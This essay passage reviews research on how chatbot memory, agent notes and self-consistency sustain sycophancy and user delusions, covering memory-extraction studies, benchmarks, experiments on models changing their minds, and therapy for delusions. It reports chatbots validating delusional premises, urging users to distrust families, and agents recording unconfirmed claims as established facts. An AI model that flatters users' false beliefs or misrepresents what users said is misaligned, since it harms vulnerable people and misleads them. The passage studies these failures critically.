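Bensal and colleagues conclude that memory extraction is the main cause of sycophancy, because it keeps the misconception and drops the correction. In their test, the sycophancy rate on moral questions was 31.2 per cent with extracted memories. It fell to 21.4 per cent when they put the full conversation under the same "Available memories" heading, and to 12.6 per cent when they also removed the heading. The heading therefore had nearly as large an effect as extraction.

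One study found that prose summaries caused less sycophancy than extracted memories at every length tested, with no consistent difference between short and long summaries. A memory can apparently be very short without doing much harm, provided it covers both sides of the conversation. These results don't fit well with the study's description of extraction as "lossy compression", which suggests that the problem is how much the system leaves out.

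The three systems also differed in how much the assistant's behavior in one session affected the next. Zep's rate on moral questions was 24.8 per cent when the assistant had agreed with the user and 15.7 per cent when it had pushed back. Mem0's rates were 43.7 and 42.1 per cent, so firmly correcting the user in one session did little to lower the rate in the next.

Whether the user accepted the correction made much more difference. When the user did so before the conversation ended, Mem0's rate fell from 42.1 to 6.9 per cent and MemOS's from 31.0 to 5.8 per cent. This is encouraging for ordinary misconceptions but less so for delusions, because someone with a delusion is by definition unlikely to take it back.

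Accurate memories can also correct a model. When the user had been right, memories corrected the model's initially wrong answers in 72 to 87 per cent of cases on moral questions and about 40 per cent on science. The moral figures come from only about ten questions, because GPT-5.2 got so few wrong, and the full conversation corrected nearly as many. But the corrections support a simple explanation of all these results, that the model tends to adopt whatever the memory contains.

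### Agreement and perspective sycophancy

MIST's users are language models, but *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used conversations from 38 real people, all students at American colleges. For two weeks, the students asked a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini their everyday questions in one continuous conversation. They made an average of 90 queries each, or about 34,000 tokens including the replies.

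Jain and colleagues distinguish two kinds of sycophancy. Agreement sycophancy protects the user's good opinion of themselves through excessive affirmation or flattery. Perspective sycophancy is excessive mirroring of the user's viewpoint, which doesn't require praise. A chatbot that explains a news story to a conservative in conservative terms, without telling him he is right, may show perspective sycophancy without agreement sycophancy.

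To measure agreement sycophancy, the researchers took ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the poster was at fault in all ten. A model's advice counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the user had done anything wrong. Five models gave advice with no context, with a student's full conversation, and with a memory profile the researchers had distilled from that conversation.

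| Model | Sycophantic advice with no context | Change with the full conversation | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

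For three of the five models, a short profile raised sycophancy far more than the conversation it came from, much as in MIST. The profile came in a prompt that told the model to personalize its answers, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the profile's contents. A model's accuracy in describing a student's personality made no significant difference to how often it took their side. Some of the effect didn't depend on personal information, since unrelated conversations that ChatGPT had generated about factual topics and writing tasks raised sycophancy by 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama.

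Perspective sycophancy, by contrast, increased only when the model could infer a student's politics. The students rated how closely explanations of ten political topics, such as immigration and taxes, matched their own views. Having a student's conversation in the context did not raise these ratings by itself, but they rose by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale when the model inferred the student's politics very accurately. Jain and colleagues measured this for only two models and didn't test it with memory profiles.

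GPT-4o's replies to Lee, the invented user who thought he was living in a simulation, contained little flattery but accepted his premises, which looks more like perspective sycophancy. If Jain and colleagues' result carries over to delusions, a memory would produce this kind of reply only if it revealed the user's belief, while general instructions to personalize might be enough to produce flattery.

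### Agents that write their own notes

Personal agents are assistants that carry out tasks as well as answering questions. They write notes for later use, sometimes including procedures to follow. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 16 models in two of these agents, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, on 1,600 tasks. In each task, the user makes a dubious claim during a five-turn chat. The researchers then wipe the conversation and open a new chat with three neutral questions, so that only the agent's notes carry over.

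In one task, the user insists that discarding belongings is never right and promotes "Sentimental Archiving", a method of keeping everything. The agent records this as the user's preference. In a new chat, the user asks for a decluttering guide for clients without mentioning the method, and the agent tells the clients to catalog every item under Sentimental Archiving.

Later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1 per cent of runs where the agent had saved it, compared with 35.6 per cent where it hadn't. The second figure is well above zero because a model can side with a claim without a saved note. An agent that saves a claim has usually also been more receptive to it, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of saving. However, the gap was still 28.4 percentage points when Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task.

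Newer models did much better. In Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8 per cent with GPT-5.5 to 15.2 per cent with GPT-6-Sol. But saved claims still affect models that behave better in conversation. Across the newest model in each of four families, the failure rate was 40.8 per cent with a saved claim and 16.8 per cent without one.

In 38.8 per cent of runs, the agent recorded the claim in its notes with more authority than the user had given it, for example by turning an opinion into a settled fact about the user's background. In a quarter of runs, the note no longer showed that the claim came from the user.

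Agents may store their own suggestions as if the user had confirmed them. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined what two agents stored about proposals the user had never responded to. The agents recorded 86 to 100 per cent of the proposals they kept as confirmed information or facts about the user.

Memory across sessions can hide where an idea came from. Suppose a user makes a vague remark about numbers, a chatbot gives it a grand name and calls it a theory, and the user doesn't object. If the memory system records the theory as the user's own, the chatbot will treat it as the user's belief in the next session. Developing the theory further would then look like mirroring the user, although the chatbot would be building on its own earlier output.

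### Two benchmarks with alarming numbers

For their benchmark, Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 200 questions designed to reveal sycophancy caused by memory and 200 designed to reveal "cross-domain leakage", in which a memory about one part of the user's life improperly affects an answer about another. The median failure rates were 97 per cent for sycophancy and 53 per cent for leakage. GPT-5.2 did best, at 59 per cent for sycophancy and 4 per cent for leakage.

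These figures don't show how often memory causes trouble in ordinary use, because the researchers used a search algorithm to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, then kept those that also worked on other models. Each model also answered each question three times and failed if any answer was bad. A model with an independent 50 per cent chance of giving a bad answer each time would therefore fail 87.5 per cent of the questions. Pulipaka and colleagues consider their sycophancy scenarios a fair approximation of the risk in real products, but this is hard to accept given how they chose the scenarios. The benchmark is better evidence that the memories caused the failures, because failures dropped substantially when the researchers removed the memories.

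*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long et al., 2026) tests for "over-personalization" with 1,700 questions based on long dialogues involving 20 people. Adding memory cut models' scores by 26.2 to 61.1 per cent. Most of the questions test for irrelevant personal references and repetitive answers, so these totals are a poor measure of sycophancy, which the paper also scores separately. On a scale where 100 means complete resistance to sycophancy, memory lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on questions containing factual errors from 81 to between 38 and 44, depending on the memory system.

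In another of their tests, on false memories, the user refers to something that isn't in the stored notes, and the model should decline to confirm it. GPT-4o-mini scored 68 on this test without memory and between 22 and 27 with it. A user who wrongly believes that the chatbot once verified his discovery might therefore get it to confirm that it did.

Hu and colleagues also measured attention, which is how heavily a model weights each part of its context as it writes. Per token, the models gave the memories more than twice as much attention as the question. Attention is only a rough guide to what determines an answer, but this result fits Bensal and colleagues' finding that models defer to text labelled as memory.

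### From advice questions to delusions

These studies measured how models answer factual, moral, political and advice questions. The only real users were students who mostly wanted help with coursework and everyday life. None of the studies tested memory's effect on a real user's delusion or measured whether the replies changed what anyone believed.

The results suggest that the risk will depend on the kind of delusion. Memory hardly affected mathematics and had only a small effect on science, where the models had good independent grounds for their answers. That is mildly reassuring about grandiose theories like Brooks's, at least those specific enough to check. A belief that the neighbors are watching is more like the advice questions, where memory had much larger effects, because in both cases the chatbot has only the user's account to go on.

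A careful model that relies on memory might also lack the kind of evidence that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 found in Lee's long transcript. A note that Lee is interested in simulation theory and keeps a log of glitches would record the theme but not the deterioration. When OpenAI introduced memory, it said it was steering ChatGPT away from storing sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked it to. There are good privacy reasons for this, but the chatbot could end up storing a user's theory about surveillance and not his history of psychosis.

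Studies of real delusional conversations don't settle the matter either. Mehta and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the chat logs, but the model resets every influence to zero at the start of each conversation, so it can't show what carried over from earlier ones. Their estimates do suggest why carryover could matter. The user's influence on the chatbot faded quickly within a conversation, but a stored belief doesn't fade like that, because the software can insert it again in every new chat.

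Researchers could test part of this without involving anyone who is ill. They could run a transcript like Lee's through several memory systems, give one group of models the resulting notes and another the full transcript, and compare how the two groups respond to the user's next message.

### Fixing the notes

Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0, whose sycophancy rate on moral questions was 41.0 per cent in this test. Warning that the memories might reflect misconceptions reduced the rate to 26.5 per cent. Extracting the assistant's statements as well as the user's reduced it to 20.3 per cent, and replacing extraction with a prose summary of both sides reduced it to 12.8 per cent. Models with either of the last two changes also did slightly better on a separate test of recall.

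Each change has drawbacks. To include the assistant's statements, the researchers relabelled them as the user's, and the system then recorded that the user "holds conflicting views". The summaries have no way of reconciling new information with old, so they would probably get worse as contradictions accumulated over months of use. Even in the best result, the rate was about twice that with the full conversation.

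Filtering out irrelevant memories doesn't suit this problem. When Pulipaka and colleagues had a second model choose which memories to pass on, leakage fell from 50 to 31 per cent, but sycophancy barely changed. This makes sense because a user's belief about surveillance is highly relevant to a question about surveillance. A much stricter filter, based on how similar each memory was to the question, cut sycophancy from 88 to 14 per cent, but it blocked so many useful memories that the models failed 97 per cent of the questions that needed them.

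Mao and colleagues used a single model, MiniMax-M3, to compare ways of undoing a claim after an agent has heard it. In Hermes-Agent, later answers on the same subject relied on the claim in 36.3 per cent of runs. If the user took the claim back in conversation, the figure fell only to 33.6 per cent. Asking the agent to correct or delete its note lowered the figure to 30.3 per cent, and telling the agent to treat all its notes as unverified lowered it to 27.8 per cent. A strong instruction not to save such claims worked about as well as correcting the notes afterwards.

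Retraction did far more in Bensal and colleagues' test, where the user backed down before the memory system had processed the conversation. The two tests differ too much to compare their numbers directly, but a retraction plausibly works best before the system has saved anything. By the time a user recovers from a delusion, the system will usually have saved memories of it. Finding and deleting those memories would probably help more than telling the chatbot that it was all a mistake. Deleting the old conversations isn't enough, because ChatGPT keeps the memories it took from a chat until the user deletes those too.

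## How a shared narrative becomes locked in, and what breaks it

A narrative that a user and a chatbot have built together can outlast their conversation in both the user's memory and the chatbot's. Deleting the chatbot's memories of a delusion doesn't change what the user remembers, and if the chatbot keeps them, it may bring up the delusion after the user has recovered.

A shared narrative is locked in if, after the messages that produced it stop, the user still believes it and good evidence doesn't change his mind. Both conditions are necessary. Someone who learned at school that pi is exactly 22/7 may believe it for decades, but only because nobody has corrected him. Another person may dismiss every objection while ChatGPT supplies the rebuttals, then give up the belief a week after he stops using it.

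The narrative can persist in the user, the model or the stored record even after it is gone from the other two, so each needs its own version of the test.

| Holder | What to take away | Signs of lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| User | Contact with the chatbot | He still holds the belief weeks later, and evidence from a source he trusts doesn't change it |
| Model | The earlier conversation and any memories of it | It endorses the belief in a blank chat and goes on doing so when someone objects |
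| Stored record | Further conversation about the belief | Saved memories or documents still present the belief as fact after the user has taken it back |

By this test the model is almost never locked in. Its parameters don't change during a chat, so a blank chat contains no trace of the narrative unless the company has since trained the model on the conversation. But a stored record stays the same until somebody edits it. Users can also carry the record between chats themselves. One participant in the study by Moore and colleagues pasted a message describing the chatbot's persona into several conversations to preserve it.

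Allan Brooks probably wasn't locked in, since he gave up his theory the day Gemini dismissed it. But he had resisted correction from his brother, so whether someone seems locked in can depend on who corrects them.

### Lock-in across a population

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu et al., 2025) uses "lock-in" more broadly, to mean the irreversible entrenchment of a belief across a whole group of people and AI systems. In its mathematical model, the outcome depends on the number of agents, N, and on how much the people and the AI trust each other, λ₁ and λ₂. The group's shared estimate moved towards the truth when (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ was 0.9, but settled on a false value in every simulation when the product was 1.1.

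For a shared narrative to lock in, a single user and a chatbot would need trust levels whose product exceeds 1. In a group of 101 agents, trust levels just above 0.1 would be enough. The two influences multiply, as they do in the linear model of one conversation.

Qiu and colleagues propose detecting lock-in by a loss of diversity in the group's beliefs. That measure would miss Brooks, because his theory was his own and, if anything, added to the diversity. Their definition is also stricter about time. A delusion that resists correction for a year but later clears up with treatment counts as locked in by the test above, but not by their definition.

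### What keeps a user attached to the belief

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 185 accounts sent to the Human Line Project. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners and others wrote the rest. Clinicians found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 accounts. Symptoms had lasted a median of four months in the accounts that gave a duration. Only eight accounts mentioned recovery, and 30 described ongoing symptoms.

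Eight out of 185 is not a recovery rate, because the form for relatives had no question about recovery and the clinicians often disagreed about whether an account mentioned it. The figures also don't show whether symptoms continued after people stopped using the chatbot, which a test for lock-in would need to measure.

Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people who said they had been through such a spiral. They had often started with practical tasks, then moved on to emotional support, role-play or joint work on an expansive theory. Some publicized the work, contacted outsiders or pursued patents. This might make the belief harder to drop, because abandoning the theory would mean admitting the mistake to everyone who had heard about it.

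Giving up the belief can also mean giving up a new identity. In *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, the team's poster for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, one participant describes a "shortcut to being remembered". Another believed that the Tao was speaking directly to them and had given them a job. Losing a belief like that is harder than being wrong about a fact, and it gets harder with every month spent on it. This is a plausible source of belief entrenchment, the user-to-user pathway, though nine interviews aren't enough to establish how strong it is.

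The people who might object can drop out of the user's life. Morrin and colleagues found social isolation in 57 per cent of the accounts and a relationship breakdown in 33 per cent. Their published totals imply that about 84 per cent of the accounts by relatives and others mentioned isolation, compared with 31 per cent of users' own. Part of the gap may exist because the relatives' form asked about isolation directly. Another possible reason is Nielsen and Osler's idea that a chatbot hides isolation from the user. Companionship was the most common reason for using the chatbot, so some of these people were presumably lonely already, and it is unclear whether the isolation or the chatbot use came first. But in some of the reported cases that Aquilina and colleagues collected, the chatbot urged users to cut social ties or distrust their families.

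Yang and colleagues' participants also rejected the concerns of people around them, including relatives. The chatbot's strong validation had sometimes made it an "intellectual authority", in the researchers' words. One person tried to get the chatbot to help analyze the spiral, which meant relying on the source of the belief to evaluate it.

Users can still feel affection for a chatbot after it has lost that authority. All 19 people in Moore and colleagues' study expressed affection for the chatbot, and 15 expressed romantic interest. One accepted that the chatbot might have lied, but told it that "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight". Such a user may no longer believe the story but still return to the chat where it continues.

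### Consistent until someone objects

People often observe that language models stand by what they have already written, as the chatbots in the delusional transcripts appeared to do, but also that they back down too easily when challenged. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found both of these seemingly conflicting tendencies in the same model.

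Researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitudes of cities. After each answer, they told it that another model had given the same answer, the opposite answer or an answer hidden behind "xx". They had invented this adviser, and the prompt gave its accuracy as anything from 50 to 100 per cent. They then asked Gemma for a final answer, either showing it its first answer or hiding it.

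Gemma changed its answer in 32.5 per cent of cases when its first answer was hidden, and in 13.1 per cent when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, the figures were 85.0 and 39.2 per cent. When the first answer was visible and the adviser agreed or offered no advice, Gemma never changed its answer.

In a very easy task, picking the even number out of two, the researchers replaced Gemma's answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed that answer 74.5 per cent of the time, so it wasn't simply copying what it had written. Whether it keeps an answer seems to depend on whose answer it is. When the prompt attributed the visible first answer to a different model, Gemma changed it in about a third of cases, no less often than when the answer was hidden.

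In the same experiment, when Gemma's own answer was hidden from it, disagreement lowered its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify, while agreement raised it by almost exactly the right amount. Even an adviser who was right only half the time, no better than chance, made Gemma change its answer more often than not unless its initial confidence was at least 77 per cent.

A worked example shows how the two tendencies combine. Suppose the model is 80 per cent sure of its answer and an adviser with 70 per cent accuracy disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should become

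(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63.

That is a fall of 17 points. A model that overreacts 2.58 times falls by 43 points instead, to 37 per cent, and switches. If it can see its own answer, the overreaction is about twofold, a fall of 34 points, but seeing the answer also adds about 21 points. It ends up at 67 per cent and doesn't switch. (These are average effects applied to a single case, so the result is only rough.)

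Someone in a delusional spiral mostly agrees with the chatbot, so he sees only its tendency to stay consistent with its earlier answers. Each endorsement stays in the context as the model's own, and nothing prompts the model to change its position. Even Brooks's reality checks mostly asked for an opinion, so they were closer to advice with the answer hidden than to advice that disagreed.

The readiness to back down can even reinforce a user's delusion. A convinced user objects when the chatbot corrects him, not when it endorses his belief, and if the model gives objections too much weight, it will retract the correction. A model with both tendencies would therefore keep its mistakes and abandon its better answers, even without any bias toward the delusion itself.

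Kumaran and colleagues found the same two tendencies in GPT-4o and a larger Gemma model. Their experiments tested answers about city latitudes rather than delusions, and the objections were presented as coming from a second model rather than a user. However, experiments on longer conversations suggest the same tendencies. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, models often gave in to argument, and in Weilnhammer and colleagues', chatbots tended to build on their own bad replies. But models don't always stick to what they said earlier. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 took back earlier replies to the invented user Lee before he had raised any objection.

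### Training models to agree with themselves

In the position paper *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) nevertheless urge developers to train models to be more self-consistent. Such training might help in cases like Brooks's. Gemini couldn't have both praised and dismissed his theory if it had given the same verdict however he framed the question. Consistency is also convenient to train for, because a developer can tell that two answers contradict each other without knowing which is right or asking raters which they prefer.

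That convenience is also the weakness, because a model can be consistently wrong. Africa and Mani (2026) make this objection in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, where misalignment means behavior that departs from what the developers intended. Suppose a model endorses a certain delusion in 30 out of 100 phrasings of a question. Training it towards its own most common answer would remove those endorsements. If it had started at 60 out of 100, the same training would have pushed it towards endorsing the delusion every time.

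The effect of training a model for consistency also depends on what it must be consistent with. Rewarding agreement with its earlier replies in the same conversation will strengthen the mechanism that sustains a delusion. Training it to give the same answer late in a conversation as it would in a blank chat might instead bring it out of the delusion. Of the models that continued Lee's transcript, GPT-4o would probably have benefited from this second kind of training. Grok 4.1 Fast would have kept the mistakes it made from the start, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 would have given worse answers.

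### New chats and second opinions

Opening a new chat removes the model's earlier replies from its context, much as Kumaran and colleagues did when they hid Gemma's first answer. This should make the model less likely to stick to the narrative. Deleting stored memories matters for the same reason.

Neither step changes what the user believes, and a few plot details can be enough to rebuild the old context, as happened with Grok. A user reintroduces the narrative if he opens a new chat by explaining his discovery and asking for help with the next step.

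*Folie a Machine*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes making it standard practice to take ideas developed with a chatbot to a different model, or at least to a fresh anonymous session, and check them there. Brooks's exit from the shared narrative is the best-known example of this working, though only on the second attempt.

When a user checks a shared narrative with a second model, how they present the material probably matters more than which model they pick. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested current chatbots on 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 people who reported delusional spirals. With this history in their context, the chatbots still showed behaviors typical of such spirals, so giving a second model the transcript and letting it continue the conversation is a poor check.

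Kumaran and colleagues' results suggest a better way to test the shared narrative. Gemma showed no special tendency to stick with an answer when the prompt attributed it to another model, so a user could present the transcript as a conversation between two other parties and ask what is wrong with it. That should remove the model's bias toward its own earlier answers, but the model may still favor whatever the user seems to want. The request would also have to hide which answer the user hopes for, and someone convinced of his discovery may be unable or unwilling to do that.

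### Friends, families and support groups

Separating the two people has had mixed results in folie à deux, and separating a user from a chatbot is also difficult in practice. One of Yang and colleagues' participants said, "I won't stop using chatbots, because I'm too productive with them." Someone who relies on a chatbot for work can't avoid it as easily as the twin sisters could avoid each other.

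Their CHI poster includes "the break" among its themes but doesn't identify a common cause for the spirals ending. Participants mostly describe how they see things in retrospect. One said, "I was just wrong," and another had taken up activities unrelated to technology. It isn't clear from these comments whether outside activities helped end a spiral or filled the time afterward.

Everyone the team interviewed came from an online community of people who had been through spirals, so anyone still convinced of their belief was unlikely to take part. People who got out can also be mistaken about why. For example, someone who started sleeping properly in the same week that a friend intervened might well credit the friend, even if the sleep was what helped.

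Brooks belongs to a support group that holds several kinds of weekly meeting. Its moderators and members told Futurism that it had pulled several users back from the edge of a breakdown. CBS News reported over 300 members across one such group and a companion group for friends and relatives. Nobody has published how many people the groups tried to help without success. Still, a fellow member might succeed where a brother fails, because he can undermine the chatbot's authority without attacking the user's intelligence, by saying that a chatbot told him the same thing, in much the same words, about a different discovery.

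Moore and colleagues propose that trained crisis responders review flagged conversations and write to the user in the chat. Many of their participants went through repeated crises while messaging, and the researchers doubt that giving out a crisis line's number is enough. This approach would reach people who have stopped listening to anyone outside the chat, but it would also require strangers to read very private conversations, and a user who already fears surveillance could take the message as proof of being watched.

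### Why contradiction can backfire

Many clinicians advise against simply telling someone that a delusion is false. In *Resist the negation reflex*, Arnold and Vakhrusheva (2016) argue that a listener who hears a delusion feels an automatic urge to deny it, partly to protect their own sense of a stable reality. The denial provokes reactance, the resistance people feel when someone seems to be forcing a view on them, and the patient defends the delusion more firmly, which invites a firmer denial. On this account, disagreement can also form a feedback loop, and a chatbot that switched from endorsing a delusion to arguing against it might only replace one loop with another.

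Their paper is conceptual, and direct observations support it only in part. For *How do psychiatrists address delusions in first meetings in acute care?* (2014), Zangrilli, Ducci and colleagues recorded 14 first meetings between psychiatrists and newly admitted patients in a Rome hospital. In 117 of the 296 relevant passages, the psychiatrist challenged the delusion or suggested another explanation. Sometimes this put patients on the defensive. One patient believed that worms were eating their body from the inside. When the psychiatrist asked how anyone could survive that, the patient answered, "Well, how do I know?" The psychiatrist then pointed out that the patient's parents disagreed, and the patient replied, "I am decomposing". So contradiction didn't work at the time, but the researchers didn't measure whether it strengthened anyone's belief.

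Brooks's case seems to be only weak evidence against the advice, even though he gave up his theory after Gemini bluntly contradicted it. He had asked for Gemini's opinion, and he had asked about a hypothetical person, so the answer didn't accuse him of anything. He had also been doubting the theory for weeks. People with a fixed delusion may not ask for an opinion at all.

Therapists can treat a delusion without arguing about it. *Helping Patients With Persecutory Delusions Find Safety* (Freeman, 2026) describes a therapy for people who wrongly believe that others mean to harm them. The therapist first acknowledges that the fear makes sense given what the patient has experienced, then points out how much harm it does. The therapist next suggests a modest alternative, for instance that the local café may now be safe enough in the daytime, and describes what the patient would gain if that were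 true. The patient predicts what will happen, goes to the café without the usual precautions and compares the result with the prediction. Patients don't have to accept that they have a delusion, and even those who are completely certain of their belief can improve a great deal.

A chatbot could suggest a trip to the café, but it couldn't provide the trust and judgment that Freeman expects of a therapist. The method also suits only some of the reported cases. Among the 102 accounts of delusions that Morrin and colleagues identified, 58 involved grandiose beliefs and 35 persecutory ones. A man who learns that he hasn't transformed mathematics has lost something, and he doesn't get the relief that comes with learning that nobody is following him.

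Even a good experience may not count as evidence to the patient. Freeman calls ideas that explain away the absence of harm "blocking beliefs", such as the idea that the persecutors are waiting for him to lower his guard. A patient normally has to come up with these himself, but ChatGPT supplied one for Brooks when it attributed the experts' silence to the seriousness of his findings.
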